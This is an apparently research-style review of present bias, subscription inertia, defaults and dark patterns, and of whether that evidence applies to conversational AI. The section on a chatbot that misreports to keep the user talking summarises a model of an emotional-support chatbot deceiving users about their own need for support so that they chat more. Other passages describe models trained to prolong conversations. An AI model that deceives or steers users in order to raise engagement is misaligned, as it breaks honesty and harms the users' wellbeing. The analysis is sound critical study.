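# Measuring how engagement-driven design affects users, and whether evidence on present bias carries over to conversational AI

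## Engagement, present bias and what a transfer would require

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by figures such as the minutes they spend in it, the messages they send, the number of days a month they open it, and whether they return in the week after signing up. Software companies can log these figures for every user at almost no cost. Engagement-driven design means choosing product features, or training a model, because doing so raises these figures. Social media is the best-known case. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in *Digital addiction* that companies continuously refine their platforms through A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a product) and often design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and short-form video to maximise engagement.

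People use conversational AI products by typing or talking in ordinary language. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini explain, write, search and program on request. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI provide a character to talk to, and the conversation itself is the product. In both, a language model writes the replies. A company that wants more engagement can change the app, for example by sending notifications, as a social media company would. It can also train the model to change its replies, for example by making them warmer or ending them with a question.

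Engagement figures are harder to interpret for a chatbot than for a feed. A person who gets a correct answer to a tax question in one message and leaves produces less engagement than someone who has to ask four times. A rise in use could mean that the product got better or worse, or that people now use it more than they want to. Behavioural economists have studied the last possibility for decades, mostly with gyms, savings plans, dull typing tasks and, more recently, phones. Their main tool is a model of present bias.

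### The beta-delta model

Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now, so that people who planned one thing do another when the moment comes. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, set out the usual formula. Write u_t for the pleasure a person feels in period t (negative if it is displeasure). At time t the person picks whatever gives the highest value of

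U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

Delta represents ordinary impatience, which reduces the value of a benefit a little more with every period of delay. Beta is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of everything in the future by the same proportion, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years. If beta is 1, the formula reduces to standard discounting, and the person sticks to plans unless something new comes up.

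Suppose a user is deciding whether to spend another hour with a chatbot late in the evening. The hour brings pleasure worth 10 at the time and a loss of 14 the next day, in tiredness and unfinished work. Let delta be 1 and beta 0.6. The day before, the pleasure and the loss both lie in the future, so beta shrinks both. The user values the hour at 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4 and plans to stop. In the evening, the pleasure is immediate and beta shrinks only the loss. The user now values the hour at 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6 and continues, although the pleasure and the loss themselves are the same as before.

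The reversal happens only when the cost falls within a certain range. At a cost of 9, the user would have planned to continue, and at a cost of 20, the user would have stopped despite the bias. With a benefit of 10, the range runs from 10 to 10/β, which is 16.7 for a beta of 0.6 and 11.1 for a beta of 0.9. A mild present bias therefore matters mainly for decisions that were already close.

How present-biased users are is separate from how well they foresee it. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) contrasts two extremes: sophisticated people, who fully foresee their present bias, and naive people, who don't foresee it at all and expect to follow today's plan tomorrow. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) covers the cases in between by adding a believed beta, usually written β̂, which is the β a person expects to have in the future. It equals β for a sophisticated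 person and 1 for a naive person, and lies between the two for a partially naive person.

In the example, users predict their own evening by comparing 10 with 14β̂. The naive user compares 10 with 14 and wrongly predicts stopping. A partially naive user with a β̂ of 0.8 compares 10 with 11.2 and makes the same mistake. A user with a β̂ of 0.65 compares 10 with 9.1 and correctly predicts carrying on, but still underestimates how strong the pull will be. Users who expect to carry on may want a commitment device, a restriction they place on their own future choices, such as a daily limit on the app, but naive users see no need for one.

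Sophistication does not always protect people, though. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 model covers an action taken exactly once. When the reward is immediate, as with seeing a film, a sophisticated person who expects to give in later has less reason to hold out now, and so gives in sooner than a naive person would. Chatting is a daily activity, so the result does not apply directly, but it is a reason to doubt that telling users about their own present bias will always help them.

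The word "bias" also implies that the behaviour is a mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge welfare from what they call the long-run perspective, meaning what a person would wish now, if fully informed, about their own future behaviour. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because it leaves open whether the behaviour is a mistake. Their caution seems especially right for companion apps, since a lonely user late at night may know something about the value of the conversation that the same user did not know when planning the day that morning.

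### Other reasons for breaking a plan

A user who stays in an app longer than they first intended may not be present-biased. Habit formation, where use today raises the desire to use tomorrow, can have the same effect. Allcott and colleagues treat habit formation and self-control problems as the two components of addiction, but they stress that habit alone doesn't necessarily make people worse off, since it may reflect learning or investment. For example, someone who spends a month learning how to get good code from an assistant may use it more the next month without regretting it. Present bias and habit formation do compound, because present bias raises use today and habit then raises it tomorrow.

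Inattention and forgetting can look just like procrastination. Ericson and Laibson describe a survey of white-collar workers in which 68 out of every 100 said that they saved too little and 24 planned to save more within two months. Over four months, 3 of them did. Present bias could explain that, but people could also have forgotten their plans, or put them off and then forgotten. Longer deadlines sometimes lower the share of people who finish a task, which helps distinguish the explanations. Forgetting can produce that pattern, whereas in a model of present bias alone extra time should do no harm. The equivalent check for a chatbot would be to show a neutral clock on the screen. If that is enough to make people stop, they had probably lost track of time.

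Switching costs explain why people stay with a product they no longer like. Moving to another assistant means exporting old conversations and teaching the new assistant the user's preferences. Even someone whose preferences are consistent over time will stay if the gain from switching is smaller than the effort. Present bias gives these costs more weight because they are immediate, so the effects of switching costs and present bias are hard to separate. Ericson and Laibson list as an open question whether the large effects of small transaction costs come mainly from present focus or through some other channel.

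People can hold wrong beliefs about the world as well as about their own self-control. The standard example is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A user who thinks tomorrow's report needs one hour, when it needs four, may chat late into the night even with a beta of 1. A user who overrates the chatbot's advice may do the same.

The last rival explanation is temptation in a narrower sense, in which resisting an available pleasure is itself unpleasant. People who experience this have consistent preferences but may still pay to have the option removed, even when they would have resisted it. A present-biased person in the beta-delta model pays for a restriction only if it changes what they will do.

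### How large beta is

Early experiments on present bias offered people a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. But people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it, so the payment date is a poor proxy for when they enjoy what it buys. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) therefore paired a money experiment with one in which participants divided tedious work between dates, reasoning that people feel effort when they exert it. They found very limited time inconsistency over money but significant present bias over effort.

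Later work has mostly found the same ordering. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that all had participants split a budget between an earlier and a later date at varying interest rates. In the 2019 working-paper version, beta averages about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. After correcting for selective reporting, Imai, Rutter and Camerer put the effort figure between 0.90 and 0.93, although one of their correction methods leaves it statistically indistinguishable from 1. The effort figures come from only nine studies.

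*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* covers a broader pool of 86 studies and gives lower estimates. It puts beta at 0.938 for money, after correction for selective reporting, and at 0.750 for everything else (95 per cent confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was weaker for effort than for rewards such as real consumption. An hour of enjoyable conversation is presumably closer to consumption than to an effort task such as typing, so the lower estimates would be more relevant.

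Measuring naivete requires data on people's predictions as well as their choices. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked online participants over three days to choose how many transcription jobs to do at various piece rates, for the same day and for days ahead, and to predict their later choices. All pay arrived on the third day. Participants took on 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, but predicted a gap of 10 per cent. These gaps imply a beta of 0.70 to 0.79 and a believed beta of 0.80 to 0.88, so participants were partially naive. Over money, beta did not differ from 1. An earlier experiment by Augenblick and Rabin, summarised by Ericson and Laibson, found a similar beta of about 0.8 but a believed beta near 1. The evidence that people are present-biased over effort is therefore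 clearer than the evidence on how naive they are.

All of these figures may understate present bias in chatbot use, where the next reply is an almost immediate and certain reward. In many effort experiments, a lottery picks which one of a participant's choices will count, so each choice has only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) gave workers a choice with an immediate and certain consequence and found far greater present bias.

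The user in the example is an extreme case compared with these estimates. In that example, a user stops if beta is above 10/14, or about 0.71. A user at the Imai average for effort would compare 10 with about 12.6 and stop, and one with a beta of 0.75 would compare 10 with 10.5 and narrowly stop. The Cerrone range includes values on both sides of 0.71. None of the estimates comes from time spent talking to a chatbot.

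### Four conditions for a transfer

Evidence of present bias from a typing task or a social media app supports a claim about a chatbot only if four conditions hold:

1. The company gains from the bias.
2. Users have the bias towards this product.
3. Some feature of the product acts on it.
4. The measurement design still identifies it, meaning that the data can separate present bias from its rivals.

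Whether the company gains from extra use depends on how it makes money. On an ad-funded feed, an extra minute brings in revenue. On a flat monthly subscription, the extra hour in the example uses computing power and brings in nothing directly. The company may still profit if heavy users are slower to cancel, if they reach a message cap and upgrade, or if it also sells advertising. It can also profit from present bias in subscribers who hardly use the product but keep putting off cancelling.

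Beta varies with what people are consuming, so an estimate for one activity is a weak guide to another. Many uses of an assistant, such as quickly looking up a recipe, have no later downside for users to ignore or regret. Even on social media, where Allcott and colleagues attribute about a third of use to self-control problems, that share differs widely from person to person.

Engagement-driven design bears on the condition about features. Allcott and colleagues separate addictive features, which users choosing in advance would rather not have, from features that are simply engaging. If the user in the example has a beta of 0.9, they stop in the evening, because the hour's pleasure of 10 is less than its discounted cost of 12.6 (0.9 × 14). If the company trains the model to end each reply with a teasing question, and this raises the pleasure to 13, the user continues, even though they had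 planned to stop because the full cost is still 14. If the company instead improves the answers, so that the hour saves work and its net cost the next day falls from 14 to 9, the user continues as planned. An A/B test that counts minutes would record the same extra hour in both cases.

Identification is the condition that researchers most easily take for granted. The obvious test of present bias is to ask people for a plan, ask again when the time comes, and count the reversals. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that this usually proves much less than it seems to, because people may learn something between the two dates. They discuss a well-known experiment in which about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about a fifth did so on the day. People with no present bias can also switch in this way.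 Suppose that, on the day, they have a 20 per cent chance of feeling so full that the unhealthy snack would be worse for them by 5, and an 80 per cent chance of liking it better by 1. The unhealthy snack is worse by 0.2 on average, so they all plan on the healthy one, and then four in five of them switch. The 2022 working-paper version also fits one set of choices about dividing up work exactly under different assumptions about what people learned and when, and about how fast the cost of effort rises. Depending on those assumptions, the implied present-bias parameter, beta, ranges from 0.15 to 8.17.

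Users often learn this way during conversations. Someone who planned to stop at ten o'clock might get an answer at five to ten that unexpectedly raises a better question. An assistant that adapts to the user adds a further complication, because the product may have changed since the user made the plan.

Strack and Taubinsky's solution is to price the choice in something the person values equally on both dates, such as money in the distant future. In the original example, with a beta of 0.6, the user would pay 4 the day before to guarantee stopping, but in the evening would demand 2.67 to stop (10/0.6 − 14). For a consistent user whose evenings vary, the evening price would change from night to night but average out to the price set in advance. A gap that persists on average points to time inconsistency, and its size gives an estimate of beta.

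Even a design that meets all four conditions measures only overuse, meaning more use than the person would have chosen in advance. It does not measure harmful steering, which is moving a user's choices or beliefs away from what the user would endorse if fully informed, to serve someone else's goal or a metric. Either harm can occur without the other, since a two-minute exchange about which insurance to buy can steer a user, and a chatbot that never gives slanted advice can keep a user up all night. Researchers measure overuse by comparing the time a user spends with the time the user had planned to spend. A comparison with the user's earlier plan doesn't work for steering, because an assistant that has changed what the user believes may also have changed the plan, so the user's choice would still match it. Detecting steering requires a benchmark from outside the conversation, such as a task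 with a known best answer, or the choices of similar people who used an assistant with no stake in the outcome.

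## How companies earn money from present bias and inertia

A company can gain from a customer's present bias by selling more of something tempting, or by selling access to something worthwhile that the customer then hardly uses. In *Contract Design and Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) work out how a company should price in each case. They call tempting products leisure goods, such as credit card spending, which bring pleasure now and drawbacks later. Worthwhile products are investment goods, such as gym visits, which take effort now and bring benefits later. Customers in their model are partially naive about their present bias, so they mispredict how much they will use what they sign up for.

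### Pricing against a wrong forecast

Suppose each visit costs a gym $5 to provide, and the gym charges $5 a visit plus a monthly fee. A naive customer expects to go ten times a month but will go only four, because on the day the effort is immediate and beta shrinks only the health benefit. If the gym takes $1 off the price of a visit, the customer expects to save $10 a month and will accept a $10 higher fee. The gym gives up $4 on the four actual visits but collects the extra $10. It therefore has a reason to price visits below cost, until the low price attracts so many extra visits that further cuts would reduce its profit.

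Naive customers underestimate how much they will use a leisure good. Suppose a customer expects to use an app for 10 hours a month but will use it for 20. If the company raises the hourly price by $1, it has to cut the fixed fee by $10 to keep the customer, but it collects an extra $20 in hourly charges. The company should therefore set the hourly price above its cost of providing an hour of use. The naive user in the late-evening chat example expected to stop, so an hourly charge would not have deterred that user from signing up. When the evening came, the hour was worth 1.6 to the user even after subtracting the discounted loss, and the company could have charged up to that amount.

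Sophisticated customers forecast their visits correctly, so the gym cannot profit from forecasting mistakes. They may still want cheap visits, because paying nothing at the door makes it easier to go. A flat fee can therefore attract people who understand their present bias as well as people who don't.

For both kinds of good, DellaVigna and Malmendier also predict that companies will make it harder to leave and charge fees late in the contract. A naive customer who expects to cancel soon gives little weight to the price of the tenth month. Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, looks instead at customers who don't foresee habit formation. The company's best contract then has a fixed fee, an allowance of cheap units and a high price for anything beyond the allowance. A chatbot plan with a monthly allowance and expensive top-ups would have the same structure.

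### What gym members paid

DellaVigna and Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006) follows 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. At the two larger clubs, people could pay $70 to $85 a month on a contract that renewed each month until they cancelled, pay ten months' fees for a one-year contract that then expired, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

The 866 monthly gym members who paid without a large employer subsidy went an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months. They paid $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 using a pass. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money by using passes for the same number of visits. Over a whole membership, the average loss was $614 out of $1,423 spent. Among members who started on the annual contract, the average loss was close to zero, which DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute to the contract expiring automatically.

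Monthly members also cancelled late, on average 2.31 full months after their last visit, which cost them about $185 at roughly $80 a month. They were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months, although they had paid extra to be able to leave at any time.

Present bias is only one possible reason that gym members choose monthly contracts with a high price per visit and then delay cancelling. Sophisticated members, who know they are present-biased, might accept the high price to commit themselves to exercising, but they wouldn't delay cancelling. Forgetful members would delay cancelling, but forgetfulness doesn't explain why they chose the monthly contract. Naivete, or underestimating one's own present bias, accounts for both behaviors. It also accounts for why members who paid more per visit tended to take longer to cancel. In a survey at a shopping mall, 48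 gym users predicted an average of 9.5 visits for the following month, while attendance at the clubs averaged 4.17. The survey was small, though, and the clubs' records covered different people.

DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that gym members were overconfident about either their self-control or how efficiently they would fit exercise into their lives. The attendance data can't separate the two, because people who wrongly expect to be less busy next month and people who wrongly expect to be less lazy both overestimate how often they will go. DellaVigna and Malmendier also accept that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings.

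### Subscriptions and replaced payment cards

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) isolate subscribers' failure to cancel. They use records from a large US payment card network for ten subscription services, which they can't name, in areas such as entertainment, security and newspapers. When a card is replaced because it expired or was lost, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the service. Doing nothing normally renews the subscription, but after a replacement, doing nothing usually ends it. Replacement is therefore a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes the default for some subscribers and not others.

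About 2% of original subscribers dropped out in an ordinary month, compared with 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. Some of them might have moved the subscription to another card, so Einav and colleagues checked whether people kept using the replaced account. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully, which makes a large shift to other cards less likely.

Two models estimate how much subscriber inertia is worth to sellers. In one, subscribers are inattentive and reconsider the subscription in a given month with an average probability of 0.18, or about once every five or six months. In the other, subscribers reconsider every month but face a switching cost, which is the effort of cancelling or, after a card replacement, of renewing. Average seller revenue is 87 per cent higher than it would be without inertia in the inattention model, and 120 per cent higher in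 the switching-cost model. The paper therefore says that cancellation frictions roughly double revenue. The effect varies widely by service. In the inattention model, inertia lengthens the average subscription from 20.4 to 23.8 months for one service and from 3.9 to 14.2 months for another.

These averages are probably somewhat high. The calculation holds the pool of initial subscribers fixed, although a newspaper experiment found that automatic renewal deters some people from signing up. It also treats every departure as permanent, but about a fifth of accounts that stopped for two months or more restarted within the 25 months of data.

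Neither model includes present bias, although putting off cancellation could produce the same pattern as forgetting or a high switching cost. Some of the estimated switching costs are implausibly high. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more, but they call their evidence circumstantial. The two models give similar estimates for one policy. Requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45 per cent of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48 per cent in the switching-cost model.

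### How far a company can exploit naivete

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, use a model of competing lenders to argue that even slightly naive customers can suffer large losses, and that competition doesn't prevent this. Suppose a borrower with a beta of 0.75 can repay $100 on time or $130 later. When the payment falls due, the later $130 feels like $97.50 (0.75 × 130), so the borrower puts it off. But if the borrower believes their beta is 0.8, they predict that the $130 will feel like $104, and they sign up expecting to pay on time.

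If the borrower is instead almost sophisticated, with a believed beta of 0.76, the lender only has to raise the later payment to $132. That will feel like $99, but the borrower predicts it will feel like just over $100 and so again expects to pay on time. The penalty is no smaller, even though the borrower is less mistaken. These values for beta and believed beta are close to those Cerrone and colleagues estimated from transcription work.

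Competition doesn't remove the penalty, because a lender that dropped it would have to charge more up front, and borrowers who don't expect to pay the penalty would see only a worse offer. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that banning large penalties for small delays can raise welfare, because borrowers then lose less money when they make small mistakes. *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2015) adds that profits from naive customers push visible prices below cost, which draws too many people into the market.

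A company that knows which customers are naive can do more harm. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, give the example of a monopoly bank, half of whose customers accidentally overdraw by $2 more than they expect. If the bank can't tell customers apart, it charges everyone $1 for each dollar of overdraft. If it can, it charges naive customers $2 per dollar and the others nothing. Each naive customer's loss then doubles from $2 to $4, and total welfare falls from $4.50 to $4 per customer. In some other markets they model, perfect knowledge of who is naive leaves total welfare unchanged or raises it, but it never makes some people better off without making others worse off.

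Heidhues and Kőszegi had limited direct evidence that companies discriminate in this way. A chatbot company could do so more easily than a bank. A user who writes every Sunday that they will go to bed earlier that week, but is still chatting at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, has shown the company a lot about the gap between their beta and believed beta.

All these models fix the number of naive customers in advance. Balzer and Young's *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (September 2026) instead lets customers become sophisticated by putting in time and effort. If a contract costs naive customers $50, everyone who can work this out with less than $50 worth of effort will avoid it. A monopolist that exploits customers more deeply therefore earns more from each naive customer but has fewer of them. This leads it to limit the exploitation, which also protects those who stay naive, but not to stop altogether.

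Remedies such as education and competition can leave naive customers worse off. If an education campaign mainly reaches people who would easily have spotted a bad contract themselves, the remaining naive customers are the ones least likely to react to worse terms, so the company can make its terms worse. Competition can also deepen exploitation, because rivals try to make their contracts as attractive as possible to naive customers and have to recover the cost later.

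Balzer and Young argue that people can allow for losses they don't specifically foresee, because they may know they are prone to such mistakes in general or may learn from experience. They cite evidence from payday lending, where only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underpredicted their future borrowing. People have much less reason to learn from small monthly charges, such as a forgotten chatbot subscription.

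### What AI companies earn from use

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, adverts may appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026), they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google also has adverts in its generative AI products, while Anthropic has none.

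OpenAI still earns little from adverts relative to the size of its audience. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the company reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, when more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, although some of those users had plans without adverts. OpenAI also sells consumer subscriptions, services to businesses, and pay-per-use access for developers, and each source of revenue rewards a different kind of behaviour.

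| Source of revenue | An extra hour of use | A customer who stops using the product but keeps the account | Customer mistake that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Computing cost, no direct income | Full fee at almost no cost | Overestimating future use; delaying or forgetting cancellation |
| Adverts | Advert income minus computing cost | No income | Using the product more than planned |
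| Payment by use | Income minus computing cost | No income | Using the product more than planned |

A chatbot company that charges a flat fee makes money the way a gym does. It charges nothing for an extra message, which is below cost, and it earns its largest margin on people who pay but don't use the product. DellaVigna and Malmendier's reasoning implies that this pricing is right for an investment good, such as a language tutor that people expect to use more than they do, and that a company should charge by the hour for a companion app that people use more than they planned. But many customers dislike paying by use, so a flat fee is weak evidence of which mistake, if any, a company expects its customers to make.

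The company also wants its subscribers to stay interested, because absent subscribers eventually cancel. A subscriber who visits briefly every day costs less to serve than a heavy user and is probably less likely to cancel than an absent one. A subscription business can therefore care much more about how many days a month people return than about how long each visit lasts.

Advertising income depends on what people use the chatbot for, as well as how much they use it. Axios reports that ChatGPT's adverts can't appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. A long conversation about loneliness should therefore earn little or nothing from adverts, while a short one about which washing machine to buy could earn something. OpenAI's page *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that the company matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to adverts,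 and that adverts do not influence the answers.

Companies have reason to limit adverts if they want to keep their users. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, an advert brings in money at once but makes the user more likely to leave. Answers without adverts earn nothing at first, but they build up the experience that keeps people coming back and eventually leads them to subscribe. The company should therefore show an advert only when the immediate income exceeds that long-run value, and competition strengthens the case for answers without adverts. In simulations, showing many adverts raised revenue at first but later drove away users and subscribers, and switching to fewer adverts afterwards did not fully make up for the losses.

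This is mildly reassuring about adverts, but not about overuse. In the model, a user's experience grows with every advert-free answer they engage with, whether or not they would have chosen that use in advance. The main version of the model also assumes that subscribers never leave, so it doesn't count what the company earns from forgotten subscriptions.

### A chatbot that misreports to keep the user talking

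A company that gains from longer conversations may also gain from misinforming users, even if they have no present bias. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional support chatbot that can detect whether a user needs support, but whose objective is to keep the user chatting either way. The user wants to chat only when they need support, and knows how often the chatbot misreports that need.

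Suppose a user needs support on 30 "bad" evenings out of 100, and chats only if the chance that an evening is bad is at least one half. With no message from the chatbot, the user never chats, which is the right choice on the 70 good evenings. The chatbot gets the most chats by reporting a bad state on all 30 bad evenings and on 30 of the good ones. The user knows that half of these 60 reports are true, and so is just willing to chat. The user now makes the right choice on the 30 bad evenings, by chatting, and on the other 40 good evenings, by not chatting. That is still 70 evenings, so the user's expected payoff is unchanged, but they chat on 60 evenings instead of none.

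Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception need not harm the user, but they compare the deceptive chatbot with one that provides no information. Under the model's payoffs, a fully honest chatbot would let the user make the right choice on all 100 evenings, and the user would chat on 30 of them. The misreporting deprives the user of the whole value of that honest information.

In an extension, users have some sense of their own mood, so the chatbot must give fewer false reports to stay believable. If that sense is right 80 per cent of the time, the false reports fall from 30 good evenings to about 7 or 8. The result also depends on users knowing the chatbot's strategy. If they wrongly believed its reports were always true, it could report a bad state every evening. They would then chat on all 100 evenings and be right on only 30, which is much worse than having no chatbot.

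## Experiments on defaults and friction

A bank that replaces a subscriber's payment card changes the subscriber's default by accident, but researchers can also change defaults on purpose. They offer two groups the same options at the same prices, vary only what happens to people who do nothing, and compare the results. Experiments on friction are similar but vary the steps, delays or discomfort involved in reaching an option. If people had settled preferences and the steps took no time or effort, both groups would choose alike, so any difference shows that choices depend on how the options are presented.

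The best-known example concerns 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many US employers offer. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a company that began to enrol new staff automatically. Of the staff hired under the new rule, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. Both groups were free to join or leave.

If automatic enrolment puts nobody off saving, then out of 100 employees, about 49 save under either rule, 14 save under neither, and 37 do whatever the default is. The comparison can't show what these 37 people want. They might want to save but never get round to signing up, or they might need the money now but never get round to opting out.

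The comparison also doesn't show why employees stay with the default. Madrian and Shea name two likely reasons, inertia and a belief that the default is the company's investment advice. Present bias can cause inertia. Suppose that filling in a form takes effort worth 10, and that each day of delay loses the employee 1 later on. With a beta of 0.75, the employee weighs doing it today at 10, but doing it tomorrow at only 0.75 × (10 + 1) = 8.25. The employee puts it off and faces the same comparison the next day. A naive employee could keep delaying for a year and lose 365 to avoid effort worth 10.

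An employee with a beta of 1 compares 10 with 11 and fills in the form today. But an employee who doesn't fill it in may have forgotten, may trust the company's choice, or may expect to leave before the benefits add up to 10. As with subscriptions, these cases look the same as present bias in the company's records.

### What happened to the pension savings

Automatic enrolment raises the number of savers more reliably than it raises savings. Many of the automatically enrolled employees kept the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination that few employees had picked themselves. Madrian and Shea's article, as quoted in Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011), mentions simulations in which automatic enrolment lowers total savings after only a few years. That can happen if people who would eventually have chosen a higher rate stay at the default.

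*Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) tracked savings over a longer period. Nine firms had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, for new staff only. The study compares 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, and assuming that 85 per cent of people accept the yearly increases, gives a rise in saving of 2.6 per cent of income, while the full calculation gives 0.6 per cent.

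Part of the gap closes because employees who were not automatically enrolled sign up or raise their contributions later. Many people also change jobs before they earn the right to keep their employer's contributions. When they leave, they take out 42 per cent of their balances in cash.

The yearly increases were also less popular than earlier work had suggested. A previous study found that making them the default raised acceptance from about 25 to 85 per cent, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. Across 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that contributions actually rose for 43 per cent of employees on the first increase date and for 29 per cent by the third. Records from the pension company Vanguard show higher acceptance, about 60 per cent. Even using Vanguard's rates, Choi and colleagues estimate a long-run effect of only 1.1 per cent of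 income for enrolment and increases together. Their calculation assumes that people who change jobs move to a firm with the same kind of plan and behave as they did before.

The blog post *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025) presents this as the "crown jewel" of nudge research losing 76 per cent of its effect. The early studies found a real effect in the first year, but it later faded, partly because people in the comparison group caught up. If a chatbot company switches notifications on by default, the effect could also fade as annoyed users gradually find the setting.

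Present bias could explain both the initial rise and the later loss. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which present bias keeps people enrolled while leaving takes effort, then leads them to spend the money once a job change lets them withdraw it. But they also cite a model by Choukhmane that explains the enrolment pattern with a $250 cost of making any change, frequent job moves and employer contributions that vest slowly. Researchers have studied pension defaults for more than twenty years without settling how much of the inertia comes from present bias.

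### Dark patterns and autoplay

Unlike pension defaults, which are usually meant to help, dark patterns are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into an action. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested such designs on survey participants who received what they believed was a real offer of a data protection and identity theft plan. The control group could accept or decline on one screen. A mild dark pattern recommended accepting and put refusal behind a button for other options. An aggressive version added more screens before participants could refuse.

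In the control group, 11 per cent accepted the plan, compared with 26 per cent of people who saw the mild version and 42 per cent of those who saw the aggressive one. These figures exclude people who abandoned the survey. Counting them as refusals lowers the last figure to 37 per cent, according to slides published by California's privacy regulator, CPPA (2022). This implies that roughly one in eight people shown the aggressive version abandoned the survey. The aggressive version also angered participants, while the mild one caused no noticeable backlash. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version.

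People's preferences are easier to infer here than in the pension studies. Accepting and declining took the same effort in the control group, and 89 per cent declined. A pension plan has no such neutral version unless the company makes every new employee choose, because employees who do nothing must be either enrolled or left out.

Netflix's autoplay default applies many times in an evening, starting the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer does something. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 38 regular viewers to switch autoplay off and another 38 to leave it on for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants requested their viewing records from Netflix, including six months of earlier data. Switching autoplay off cut viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17 minutes.

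The gap between one programme and the next grew by only about 24 seconds. A viewer would need more than 50 such gaps a day to lose 21 minutes that way. Most of the reduction must therefore come from people stopping earlier, even though they could still have continued with one press of the "next episode" button.

It is less clear that the lost minutes were unwanted. Participants generally felt in control of their viewing beforehand, and they disagreed about whether switching autoplay off was worth the inconvenience. The study also excluded anyone who had already switched it off, the people with the clearest objection to it. Participants knew which group they were in, and many shared an account, so the records may include other people's viewing. The experiment is good evidence that a small default can change how long people watch, but it did not compare their viewing with how much they had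 planned to watch.

### The dispute over effect sizes

Defaults and friction are types of nudges, which change how options appear without banning any of them or changing their prices much. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger effects than information or reminders. They also found moderate publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

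Publication bias can produce a figure of that size even when the true effect is small. With 50 people in each group, a trial reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only if it finds a difference of at least about 0.4 standard deviations. If journals publish only the trials that reach this threshold, the published average will be at least that large, whatever the true effect is. In *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data by combining several models of how journals select results. They estimated an effect of 0.04, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.14. For structural changes such as defaults, the evidence was too weak to establish whether there was an effect.

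That average covers very different interventions, so it doesn't mean every nudge fails. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the publication bias by obtaining every trial, published or not, that two large US nudge units had run for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the nudges raised the share who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average was 8.7 points in a comparison sample of trials from academic journals. They attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

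The government trials mostly changed letters, emails and other messages, so the 1.4-point figure is a poor guide to the effect of defaults. Evidence on defaults also comes from large sets of company records, such as those on pensions and replaced payment cards. The Netflix and dark-pattern results are more exposed to publication bias, and the Netflix sample of 76 is so small that the true effect could easily be well below 21 minutes.

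A company with millions of users can test twenty versions of a message, measure each one accurately and keep the best. Even if most of the twenty do nothing, users will see the one that works, so the average effect of nudges is the wrong measure for a company.

### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

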